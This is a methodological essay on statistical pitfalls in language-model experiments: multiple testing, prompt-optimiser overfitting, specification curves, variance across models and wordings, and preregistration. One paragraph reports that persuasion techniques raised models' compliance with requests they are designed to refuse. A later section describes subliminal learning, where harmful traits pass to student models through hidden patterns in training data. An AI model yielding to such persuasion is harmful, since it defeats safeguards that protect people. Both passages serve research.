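False-discovery-rate control is more lenient. It allows some false successes but limits their expected share among the cues that pass. In the usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the researcher ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each a limit of 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of tests. The researcher then finds the last p-value that is at or below its limit, and passes that cue and every cue ranked before it. Here is an invented example with ten cues.

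| Rank | p-value | Limit | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No |
| 7 to 10 | 0.20 or more | 0.035 to 0.050 | No |

The cue at rank 2 is outside its own limit but still passes because ranks 3 and 4 are within theirs. Six cues would pass without correction, and only one would pass with Bonferroni. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positively related ones. This method suits a first screening, when the cues that pass will be tested again. It is a weaker basis for a claim about a single cue, because it limits errors only across the whole group that passes.

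Neither approach corrects the size of the effect. If a phrase that really adds 10 points passes the Bonferroni threshold, its reported gain will be at least 16 points.

### Retesting the winner on fresh questions

A retest deals with both problems. The researcher collects 200 new answers with the winning phrase and 200 without it, on questions not used in the search. If the phrase has no effect, its average gain in the retest is zero. The usual 9.8-point threshold applies because there is only one test. The 40-phrase search with separate control groups took 16,000 answers, so the retest adds 2.5% more.

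Retesting the winning phrase requires new questions as well as new answers. Rerunning the old questions removes luck in how the model sampled its answers, but the phrase may have won because it happened to suit those questions. This happened when Dobariya and Kumar tried very rude openings on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

Choosing a prompt and reporting its score on the same data biases that score, even if the model never saw the questions in training. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that the model's parameters stay the same while someone tries different prompts, so the bias can arise without the model learning anything.

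A retest assumes that the fresh questions resemble those on which people will use the phrase, and that the researcher uses them only once. If the winner fails and the researcher tries the runner-up on the same questions, and then the phrase after that, those questions have become part of the search. Testing ten useless phrases this way has up to a 40% chance of producing at least one "confirmed" effect.

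### Programs that learn from each result

An automatic prompt optimiser writes prompts, scores them on a set of questions, and uses the scores to write new ones, which makes the number of tests hard to define. Suppose it writes four prompts in each round and bases the next four on the winner. In ten rounds it tests 40 prompts, but a different winner in any round would have led to different prompts, so it could have tested any of about 1.4 million. If every round uses the same questions, dividing 5% by 40 no longer guarantees protection against false positives. Dividing it by 1.4 million would, but in the earlier example that raises the threshold from 16 points to more than 27. A retest on fresh data doesn't require this count, and it works however the optimiser chose its prompts.

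Hu and Tang measured how misleading an optimiser's own scores can be. In their main experiment, a Qwen model read its current instruction and four questions it had got wrong, then wrote four new versions of the instruction. A program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a set of selection questions, then repeated the process. The researchers also scored the results on 600 questions that the process never used. In preregistered runs with 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on the 600. With 256 selection questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

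They also tested GEPA, an established optimiser, with 16 selection questions. The task in TREC is to sort questions by type, in Banking77 to sort bank customers' queries, and in GSM8K to solve school mathematics problems.

| Starting prompt | Task | Gain on the 16 selection questions | Gain on 600 fresh questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | TREC | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Basic | Banking77 | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
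| Basic | GSM8K | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| GEPA's own earlier best | TREC | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| GEPA's own earlier best | Banking77 | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |

The optimiser found a much better prompt for TREC, but its own scores showed little about which gains were real. Sixteen questions is a very small set, and with 256 questions the two measures differed by at most three points when GEPA started from the basic prompt. GEPA's developers published results from separate test sets, so these figures do not undermine their claims.

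Requiring a significant improvement at every step of the search did not solve the problem. In Hu and Tang's tests, this rule rejected so many good changes that final accuracy on TREC was 7 points lower for one model and 12 points lower for another. Scoring only the starting and final instructions on 64 fresh questions removed the bias on average. A single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points, so confirming a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

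The exaggeration can also be small. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tuned prompts for eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions. The best prompt's score, on the same questions used to pick it, was 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value on average. Much of that gap arises because the reference is a weighted average of all the shortlisted prompts, so the weaker ones pull it down. A prompt that scores 40% gets only about a tenth more weight than one that scores 30%. The team also repeatedly picked the best prompt on half the questions and scored it on the other half. Measured against those results, the exaggeration was only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

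### Searches that nobody counts

Besides the cue, a researcher can vary the model, prompt, settings, scoring rule and analysis. One complete set of these choices is called a specification. Ten choices with two options each allow 1,024 specifications, and a researcher can search through them without changing the cue.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argue in *The garden of forking paths* that the problem arises even when a researcher runs a single analysis. A researcher might expect an emotional phrase to improve accuracy, but find no overall effect and notice that the phrase seems to help on hard questions. This seems plausible because easy questions leave little room to improve, so the researcher tests the hard questions and gets p = 0.03. If the gain had appeared on easy questions, the researcher could have found a good explanation for that too and tested those instead. The p-value is too small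 because it assumes that the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a study linking men's arm size to their political views. The researchers dropped two survey items that seemed unreliable among Americans, and the result became significant. Dropping them may have been right, but the decision depended on the data. Gelman and Loken think such cases are more common than deliberate searching, and that researchers who know they ran only one test find it hard to believe the criticism applies to them.

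The choice of model and prompt can be enough to produce a false positive. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) studied models that label texts for social scientists, for example by political ideology. They had 18 models label the data for 37 tasks, using several prompts, and then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts. In 94.4% of the cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt did show one. Restricting the choice to the seven best models lowered this to 69.7%.

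These figures measure what someone could do by searching deliberately. A typical choice among the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and most of the errors were missed effects. Some comparisons with no significant difference in the human labels were also near misses, which a slight change in labelling can push over the significance threshold. Someone testing a cue makes the same choices, although the study did not involve cues. Baumann and colleagues found that requiring several configurations to agree makes a false result harder to produce.

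Reporting only the best score can also inflate a result when the same thing is tested repeatedly. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that some companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score, and that Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. The researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069. The gap was within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between the two copies.

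### Anchoring under 2,430 specifications

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) uses a simulation to show how far a researcher's choices can change a conclusion about a cue. The cue was an anchor, an arbitrary number that may pull a later estimate towards it. The simulation combined nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers, giving 2,430 specifications.

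For each specification, she calculated an anchoring index, which is 0 if the anchor has no effect. Human studies typically find values of 0.3 to 0.6. Her results ranged from strongly negative, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report humanlike anchoring, no anchoring or the reverse.

Vaccaro adds that a researcher could claim to have found the effect in three models from different families. How strong this evidence is depends on how the researcher chose the models. Suppose each family has three models, and under any given settings each model has a 10% chance of showing a humanlike effect by luck. Three models named in advance will all show it 0.1% of the time. The chance that at least one model in each family shows it is (1 − 0.9³)³, or about 2%. Vaccaro's design has 270 combinations of the other choices, so the researcher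 could expect about five of them to produce three such models, one from each family. A reader who saw the results for all nine models would notice that most did not show the effect.

The simulation does not show that anchoring in models is an illusion, and Vaccaro takes no position on whether it is. Some of the variation may be real, since Bose's results suggest that an anchor matters much more when the model does not already know the answer. Some may also be sampling noise, since the paper does not state how many answers each index is based on. Results under different outlier rules reuse the same answers, so the 2,430 results come from 1,215 sets of answers.

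### How to read a specification curve

Vaccaro presents her results as a specification curve, a graph that shows the estimates from all reasonable specifications. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) introduced the method. The upper part of the graph shows one dot per specification, sorted from the lowest estimate to the highest. Marks below each dot show which model, wording or scoring rule produced it.

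Simonsohn and colleagues' main example is a study which claimed that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They identified 1,728 reasonable ways to analyse the data, with estimates ranging from one fewer death to 12 more. Only 37 of these analyses, about 2%, gave a significant result that supported the original claim, though most estimates were in the predicted direction, which could make the finding look robust. Critics had published four letters, each with an analysis in which the effect disappeared, and Simonsohn and colleagues note that nearly 1,700 such letters were possible.

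The marks under the curve help identify which choices matter. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025) reanalyzed an earlier study and found that the choice of how to model time strongly influenced the result. The marks for one statistical setting were spread evenly across all the outcomes, so that setting made little difference. If the marks for one model clustered at the high end of a cue's curve, that would suggest the effect occurs mainly in that model.

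All the specifications use overlapping data and tend to succeed or fail together, so counting the significant dots is not a valid test. Simonsohn and colleagues instead shuffle the names among the hurricanes to break any link between names and deaths, then rerun all 1,728 analyses. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a curve as favourable as the real one. To test a cue, a researcher could randomly swap the "with" and "without" labels on each question's answers and recalculate every specification.

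The curve still depends on which analyses it includes. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, ask when alternative choices are arbitrary and when one is better justified than the others. Two equally good ways to extract an answer from a reply are interchangeable, so the curve can include both. A scoring rule that counts refusals as agreement is worse than one that doesn't, and including it adds misleading points to the curve. If the question is how each model behaves, each model's results need a separate curve.

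A researcher could also choose the specifications after seeing which ones work. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which uses AI agents to reanalyze 324 finance papers, describes a way to prevent this. One agent fixes the list of specifications and the statistical tests before any agent estimates an alternative result. The agents that prepare the data are not allowed to test the effect of interest.

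### One useful cue or a class of useful cues

A company that wants a better prompt for sorting customers' emails can try as many phrases as it likes. It needs one that works on future emails, and it can test for this by retrying the best phrase on emails not used in the search. Lin treats this as validating a tool, which requires much less evidence than a claim about how models behave in general. The company doesn't have to explain why the winning phrase works, but the result applies only to that phrase, model and task.

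A claim that a class of cues works, for example that emotional phrases improve accuracy, is about the average member of the class. The best phrase is poor evidence for such a claim, even after a successful retest, because one phrase in 40 could work while the other 39 do nothing. EmotionPrompt presented its headline gain of 115% as evidence for emotional phrases in general, although the gain came from the best of eleven sentences.

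Averaging over all the phrases also makes better use of the data. In the 40-phrase example with separate control groups, the average effect has a standard error of 5/√40, or 0.8 points, so a study too small to judge any single phrase could still detect an average gain of just over two points. With a shared control group of 200 answers, the standard error of the average is 3.6 points, because chance variation in that group affects every comparison. A shared control group works well for choosing the best phrase, but it has to be much larger to support a claim about the phrases as a class.

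Sometimes the best cue in a class is the one that matters. A seller can try hundreds of product labels on a shopping agent and use only the most effective one. Zhang and colleagues describe the right measure for this case as the average performance on fresh data if someone repeated the whole search and used whatever it found each time. To show that searching among emotional phrases works better than searching among neutral ones, a researcher would try equal numbers of both and retest the two winners on the same fresh questions.

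## How many runs, wordings and models does a general claim need?

A successful retest on fresh questions shows that a phrase works on one model, with one way of presenting the task. But claims of subtle control are usually about language models in general, and running the same prompt more times does little to support that wider claim.

### Why 10,000 runs are not 10,000 subjects

People have different histories, so a study of 10,000 people shows how much responses vary from person to person. Running one prompt 10,000 times on one model is more like asking one person the same question 10,000 times and wiping her memory after each answer. The runs show very precisely how that model responds to that prompt, but they can't show how the effect varies between models or wordings, because neither changes.

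Lin calls the mistake of treating such answers as independent "pseudoreplication" and advises researchers to choose the unit of analysis before the experiment. The unit depends on the claim. For a claim about one prompt on one model, the unit is the run. Researchers need many flattering sentences to support a claim that a particular model responds to flattery, and many models to support a claim that language models in general do.

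### Three sources of error

Suppose a study tests M models and writes W wordings of the cue and task for each. It runs each wording R times with the cue and R times without. The variance of the average effect, which is the square of its standard error, is then

model variance/M + wording variance/(MW) + run variance/(MWR)

Model variance measures how much the cue's true effect differs between models, and wording variance measures how much it differs between wordings within a model. Run variance is the chance variation in the difference between one answer with the cue and one without, so it is the sum of the two answers' variances.

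In an invented example, the standard deviation is 8 points between models, 10 between wordings and 50 between runs. Fifty is the standard deviation for a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The run variance is 50² + 50², or 5,000. With one model, one wording and 10,000 runs in each condition, the run term is 5,000/10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.7 points. An observed effect of five points would be seven standard errors from zero.

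For a claim about models and wordings in general, the variance is 64 + 100 + 0.5 and the standard error is 12.8 points, so the same five-point effect could easily be due to the choice of model and wording. A researcher with only this study could calculate the standard error of 0.7 points but not the 12.8, because testing one model with one wording gives no way to estimate how much the effect varies across models and wordings.

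| Models | Wordings per model | Runs per wording in each condition | Total answers | Standard error for a general claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 12.8 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 20,000 | 8.1 points |
| 6 | 1 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 5.3 points |
| 6 | 10 | 100 | 12,000 | 3.6 points |
| 6 | 10 | 1,000 | 120,000 | 3.5 points |
| 20 | 10 | 30 | 12,000 | 2.1 points |

Testing six models with ten fresh wordings each gives a standard error of 3.6 points and takes fewer answers than the single-prompt study used. Ten times as many runs would lower the standard error only to 3.5 points, while spreading the same 12,000 answers over 20 models would lower it to 2.1.

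The table assumes that every model gets its own wordings. If all six models share the same ten, an unusually effective wording can raise all six results. The standard error is then 4.6 points if each wording has the same influence on every model, but stays at 3.6 if a wording's influence on one model is unrelated to its influence on another. Sharing wordings makes comparisons between models fairer, so a study may need some shared wordings and some that are unique to each model.

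Models from one family cause a similar problem, because they often share training data and methods. If half the model variance in the example comes from differences between families, six models from one family give a standard error of 6.3 points. Six sizes of Qwen are therefore much weaker evidence about language models in general than six models from different developers.

A simple analysis calculates one average effect per model and treats the six averages as six observations. Their spread reflects all three kinds of variance, so no formula is needed. However, the spread doesn't capture any influence that the models share. With only six observations, a 95% interval extends 2.57 standard errors either way (about nine points in the example) instead of 1.96. Lin also recommends multilevel models, which estimate the sources of variance separately, and special corrections when a study has few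 models.

The formula assumes that the tested models are a random sample from a larger population. In practice, researchers test the models they can access, and nobody can sample next year's models. A researcher who cares only about six particular models can drop the model term, which lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. The conclusion then applies only to those six, and Lin advises researchers to state the versions and dates.

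### How much does wording matter?

Researchers disagree about how sensitive models are to wording. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues varied the formatting of prompts that included worked examples, changing features such as spaces, separators and layout. Accuracy varied widely, and the best formats for one model transferred poorly to others, according to the summary in *Prompt Injection Evaluations* (2026).

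*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) traced much of this sensitivity to rigid scoring. The study ran seven models on six tests, using 12 prompt templates that differed in their instructions, option labels and requests for an answer. Multiple-choice tests are often scored by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, without reading a reply. Other rigid methods look for an answer in a fixed format. Either approach can mark a model wrong when it would have given the right answer in its own words.

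On a test of science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 percentage points across the templates when the team compared probabilities. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points when another language model judged whether the replies matched the correct answer. The ranking of the four open-weight models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. On a mathematics test, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave similarly stable results without an AI judge.

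Average scores can stay stable across templates even when results on individual questions change. People marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each test, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all correct or all incorrect. On the hardest science test the figure was 52%, so the choice of template changed the result on nearly half of those questions. The team ran the models at temperature zero, which may have exaggerated these changes.

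The study does not directly refute Sclar and colleagues, because it varied different features of the prompt. Other studies show that wording can still matter, including 2026 studies in which Zhao and colleagues tested paraphrased mathematics problems and Kumar and colleagues tested reordered options. Lin cites research in which relabelling "Case 1" as "(A)" changed models' moral judgements. Wording may matter more when a question has no correct answer, but these studies did not compare the two kinds of question directly.

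The wording variance in the formula covers only changes in the cue's effect across templates, so it can be small even when scores vary widely. If a template lowers accuracy by five points both with and without the cue, the loss cancels out. Rigid scoring can inflate the wording variance too if the cue changes the answer format under only some templates, so researchers should check the scoring first.

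### A persuasion effect on newer models

A strong effect on one model can be much weaker on others. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reported that common persuasion techniques raised one small model's compliance from 33.3% to 72.0% on requests it is designed to refuse. Their larger test of three newer models, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (2026), found a rise from 35.3% to 51.3%, but the requests and scoring had also changed, so the models may not explain the whole difference.

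### Subliminal learning and its seeds

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data that seems unrelated to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 and published it in Nature in April 2026. They prompted a "teacher", GPT-4.1, to favour a particular animal or tree, such as owls, and had it produce lists of numbers. They then trained a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite, the student named the teacher's over 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time.

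The effect also occurred with computer code instead of numbers. Students of a teacher that gave harmful answers became more likely to give harmful answers themselves, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The cue in these experiments is a hidden pattern in a large amount of training data, typically 10,000 lists per student in retests.

Researchers can question a student thousands of times, but all the answers come from one training run. Training with another seed, which changes details such as the order of the examples, might produce a student without the trait. The teacher's number lists also depend on chance, so a new set of lists might carry the trait more or less strongly. A claim that a trait passes from teacher to student therefore needs several sets of lists as well as several training runs.

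In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) usually generated six sets of lists and collected 5,000 answers from each student. They found that the choice of lists explained most of the variation between students, and the training seed much less. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) used five training seeds for each trait but trained all five students on the same 10,000 examples. Their confidence intervals therefore leave out variation from the choice of training data, which Nief and colleagues found to be the main source of chance variation.

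Mistakes with random seeds can also go unnoticed. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, examined a public dataset whose creators had used the same seed for each of about 30,000 requests to the teacher. The first numbers in the teacher's replies were only about as varied as random picks from 100 numbers, compared with nearly 800 in freshly generated data. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that some published models with supposedly different starting weights had not been initialized with different seeds. They had to train two replacements before they could test whether starting weights mattered.

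### Retests with other traits, prompts and models

The retest by van der Weijden and colleagues supports the original finding but shows that the effect is uneven. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on number lists from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump raised the share of answers naming him from 0.06% to about 78%. But the same model became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers that favoured them. The effect was smaller in Gemma 3 and almost absent in Ministral 8B. It was also generally weaker when the researchers used chess moves instead of numbers.

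When results are this uneven, researchers may be tempted to report only the traits that transferred. To prevent this, *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* proposes training one student for each trait in a list, testing every student on every trait, and calculating whether students gain more on their own trait than on the others. The researcher can exclude traits that had no effect on behaviour when given to a model directly, but has to keep those that failed to transfer. Testing students on other traits also distinguishes transfer from a general shift, since training on any numbers might increase a model's preference for dragons, for example.

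Prompt wording also matters. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen student models with Qwen's standard opening instructions, which tell the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. In one set-up, students of a teacher model that favoured wolves named wolves in 50% of answers when the test used the same instructions, and in 13% when it used none. Telling the model that it was Claude, created by Anthropic, raised the highest rate for wolves to 76% but reduced the highest rate for cats from 39% to below 3%. A researcher who tried only one animal could have concluded that the new name strengthened the effect or eliminated it, depending on the animal.

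Tang and colleagues ran the most detailed test of whether the teacher and student have to be the same model. They used versions of Pythia, a small open-weight model, that differed in their starting weights, the order of their original training data, or both. They also trained control students on numbers from teachers without the trait. The table shows how many students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical increase among those students.

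| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

The 19% in the last row is well above the level of about 2% that would be surprising by chance. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared starting model, but it is far stronger with one. The researchers counted the results from all the many training settings they tried, so these figures don't come from picking the best runs. However, the thousands of students came from a handful of Pythia models, and the strongest transfer between different models often followed long training that also damaged their language ability.

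The pattern held only partly in a second model family, OLMo. Transfer was again strongest within the same model, but sharing starting weights gave no clear advantage when the original training data differed. The advantage of using the same model also disappeared when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its number lists. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* reports that ordinary-looking text can carry positive feelings about places and politicians from one model family to another.

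### Limits stated in advance

Cloud and colleagues reported from the start that transfer occurred mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, and they offered a theoretical reason. Training a teacher to have a trait shifts its parameters away from their starting values. Under certain conditions, a student that starts from the same values and learns to imitate the teacher's output, even on an unrelated task, will shift in a similar direction. The argument does not apply to a student that starts from different values.

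This limit strengthens the claim partly because it counts against a rival explanation. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that the filtering left meaningful references to the trait in the data. If the numbers contained a reference to owls that any model could understand, students built on other models should have picked up the trait too, but they mostly did not. Cloud adds that even the model that generated the numbers could not tell which ones came from a teacher with the trait.

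The limit also let other researchers work out which result would prove it wrong. In August 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* argued for a strict version, in which teacher and student must have the same starting weights. Tang and colleagues' results contradicted it two months later. The original, weaker version still fits their results with number lists well, but it fails when the student is trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

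### Limits added after a failure

A limit added to explain a failure has much less support, because the researcher chose it to fit the result. Ministral differs from Qwen and Gemma in many ways, and a researcher could cite any of them to explain why it resisted subliminal learning. Van der Weijden and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including how its developer trained it to follow instructions, but treat them as guesses that need further work.

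A researcher who checks enough possible limits on an effect will probably find one that fits, as with the moderators of priming effects. When there are only a few models, it may fit perfectly by chance. If a cue works on three models out of six, an unrelated characteristic that divides the models into two groups of three has a 10% chance of separating the successes from the failures. With ten such characteristics, the chance that at least one does so is 65%.

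Sceptics can also infer false limits when an effect fails to appear. Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA, a method that leaves a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. The effect was weak when the added set was very small or very large, and it vanished when they trained the whole model. Feng found the same pattern with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. But the effect appeared with very small sets when Feng chose a suitable learning rate for each set-up, and it appeared with large sets and whole-model training when Feng used more data. Choosing the best learning rate may exaggerate the size of the effect, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the parameters of a small model.

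A proposed limit becomes useful when it predicts new results. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, argue that a trait transfers when adding a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state is enough to produce it. They measured how well this method produced preferences for 16 animals and compared the results with what student models learned. The two correlated at about 0.75 in Qwen, and student models learned none of the four preferences that the method completely failed to produce.

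Peacocks were an exception. The method produced a strong preference for them, but students did not acquire it after two passes through the data. They did after ten, which could mean that this preference takes longer to learn. Researchers could test this by using ten passes for every animal and checking whether the predictions improve overall. Giving extra training only to the failed cases would bias the result in the theory's favor, because it could turn wrong predictions into right ones but not the reverse.

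## Can preregistration work when an experiment costs almost nothing?

Writing a preregistration plan takes much less time than recruiting and paying human participants, but it can take far longer than running an experiment on a language model. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) used language models in place of people in economic experiments. They wrote that the benefit of preregistration is hard to see "when it costs $1 and 30 seconds to run an experiment" (quoted in Vaccaro).

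Vaccaro draws the opposite conclusion from the same fact. The cost of human studies used to limit how many versions of an experiment anyone could try, and cheap models remove that limit. A researcher can test dozens of prompts in an afternoon and publish one without readers knowing about the others. She compares this with systematic reviews of published studies. Re-analysing old results also costs almost nothing, but reviewers now widely register their plans, because otherwise they could choose which studies to include after seeing how each choice changes the result.

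The objection is stronger for the work that Horton and colleagues had in mind. They treat simulated experiments as a source of ideas that researchers then test on people, so later human data can correct a false lead. A claim that a label controls shopping agents is about the models themselves, so no experiment on people will check it.

A more serious problem is that researchers can run the study first and register it afterwards. The time stamp proves when they filed the plan, but not when they first ran the experiment. In her template, Vaccaro asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data and to disclose their pilot tests. She accepts that dishonest researchers can lie, but argues that a public record makes lying riskier. Honest researchers also benefit, because a written plan stops them from drifting towards the analysis that happens to work.

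### What to write down

Vaccaro's template requires researchers to state the exact version of each model, because a name such as "GPT-4" can cover several versions. They must also give the date of access, because providers may change a model without renaming it. They give every prompt word for word, including the developer's instructions and any worked examples, and list settings such as temperature, maximum reply length and number of retries. If another model grades the answers, researchers include its version and prompt in the plan too.

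The plan also names the main outcome, the statistical test and the treatment of refusals. A researcher who wants to show that an effect holds across models or wordings lists them all in advance and reports every result. Positive results from three models are much stronger evidence if those were the only models tested than if the researcher tested six and left out the three that failed.

Here is a short registration for an invented claim, that thanking a customer-support model in advance makes it approve more refunds.

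| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | Ending a refund request with a thank-you raises the approval rate |
| Models | A, B and C, from three developers, with version numbers and access dates; all three will be reported |
| Prompts | Full instructions attached, with ten thank-you sentences and ten neutral sentences of the same length |
| Settings | Temperature 1, replies of up to 300 tokens, one retry after a technical error |
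| Sample | 1,000 new requests; each model answers every request once with a thank-you and once with a neutral sentence |
| Outcome | Share of replies that approve the refund |
| Exclusions | None; a reply without a clear decision counts as "not approved" |
| Test | Average difference across the three models; the claim succeeds if the whole 95% interval is above two percentage points |
| Piloting | 14 sentences tried on model A with 50 other requests; thank-yous did best, so the study tests only those |
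| Exploratory | Whether the effect depends on the size of the refund |

If the models approve about half the requests and their answers vary independently, the claim succeeds only if thank-yous raise approvals by about 4.5 percentage points or more. The piloting entry shows that the researcher chose thank-yous because they worked on model A, so the results from B and C deserve more weight. If the published paper mentioned only model A, anyone could see from the preregistration that B and C were missing.

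Researchers also have to fix the number of answers in advance, because adding more is easy. A researcher who tests a useless cue after each of ten equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, has about a 19% chance of a false positive instead of 5%. Lin suggests a stopping rule based on precision rather than on whether the effect looks favourable, such as collecting answers until the 95% interval extends no more than 0.2 points either way on a five-point scale.

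Some studies need adjusting after they start. Vaccaro's template allows staged registration, in which researchers state beforehand how they will respond to each early result. In one of her examples, the researcher switches to harder questions if a pilot shows accuracy above 90%. In the refund study, the researcher could plan to switch to a prepared set of weaker requests if the models approve more than 90% of the first 100 requests with neutral sentences. Because this rule uses only requests with neutral sentences, the researcher can adjust the difficulty without learning whether thank-yous help.

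### Registering for a model that does not exist yet

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to stop researchers from running the study before they register it. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Develop the procedure on current models, trying as many prompts and settings as needed.
2. Register the final procedure, with a rule for which future models are eligible.
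3. Wait until a developer releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered procedure on the first such model.

If the plan is filed before the model is released, a researcher without early access can't have searched for prompts that work on the final version. The developer's staff and early testers could still cheat.

The rule for eligible models has to be precise enough for an outsider to apply. Otherwise a researcher who dislikes the first result could find a reason to wait for another model. Thomas and colleagues recommend naming families of models and setting limits on features such as price or the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a new family appears or an old one disappears.

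They tested the protocol on two tasks in which a language model labels data for an imaginary researcher who wants a particular result. In one, the model judged whether a person or an AI had written each of 100 scientific peer reviews. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the team assumed that people had written all of them. In the other, the model read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day had fewer calories. The researcher wanted to show that a diet programme worked, but there was no programme, and the second day had fewer calories in about half the pairs.

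The team tried 11 configurations on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Some prompts pushed towards the desired answer, for example by describing the second day as a follow-up on which people might have chosen healthier food. Other configurations changed the temperature or presented ten items at once. The team then checked whether each configuration that gave a false result on one model also gave one on the next model with usable answers.

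| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 0% written by AI | Second day lower in 50% of pairs |
| Counted as a false result | 3% or more | 53% or more |
| Share of all usable results that were false | 23 of 197 (12%) | 44 of 184 (24%) |
| False results that the next model did not repeat | 17 of 23 (73.9%) | 32 of 44 (72.7%) |

The 53% threshold is lenient. Tossing a coin 100 times gives 53 or more heads about 31% of the time, and a result would have to reach 59% to be statistically significant. Only two of the 184 diary results reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model. Thomas and colleagues chose 53% so that small shifts would count. A three-point shift could still mislead someone with more data, since it would be significant with 1,000 pairs.

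The leniency also affects how to read the 72.7%. About 76% of all diary results fell below the threshold, so a configuration that had "worked" on one model was barely more likely than any other to work on the next. Searching on old models therefore gave almost no advantage on a new one, which is a point in the protocol's favor. But the percentage blocked depends heavily on the threshold and should not be taken as a general success rate.

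False results on the peer reviews recurred 26% of the time, more than chance would suggest, since only 12% of all results were false. Four of the six that recurred came from prompts that presented ten reviews at once. Those prompts produced false results on Gemini 3 Flash, then on Claude Opus 4.6, and then on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which attributed up to 13% of the reviews to AI. The protocol offers little protection against a bias that successive models share.

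Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. Seven configurations had given false results on the latest earlier model, GPT 5.4. Six of them did not do so on Grok, but four other configurations did. Using a newer model therefore does not replace registration, because a researcher free to search on Grok could have found one of those four.

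A researcher who knows about the protocol might register whichever configuration looks most likely to survive the test on the next model. The team simulated two such strategies: choosing the configuration with the strongest false result on the current model, or the one that had worked most often so far. At least 60% of the false results still failed on the next model. For each provider separately, the figure was at least 50%, but some providers had very few cases.

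A test that rejected everything would block all false results, so the team also checked whether the protocol detects true effects. They resampled the diaries so that the second day had fewer calories in 55% to 95% of pairs. When one model detected the effect, the next model detected it about as often as the first model did on a fresh sample. This suggests that changing models reduces power only slightly when the effect is in the data. But the model in these tasks is used to measure a real difference in calories, which a better model should still find. A cue's effect is a property of the model itself, so it may not exist in the next one.

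### What does failure on the next model mean?

A cue can have a real effect on one model and none on its successor. In Dobariya and Kumar's retest, for example, threats clearly lowered GPT-5-nano's score but slightly raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's. If someone had found the drop in GPT-5-nano and preregistered a test for it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the test would have failed, even though the original finding could be sound.

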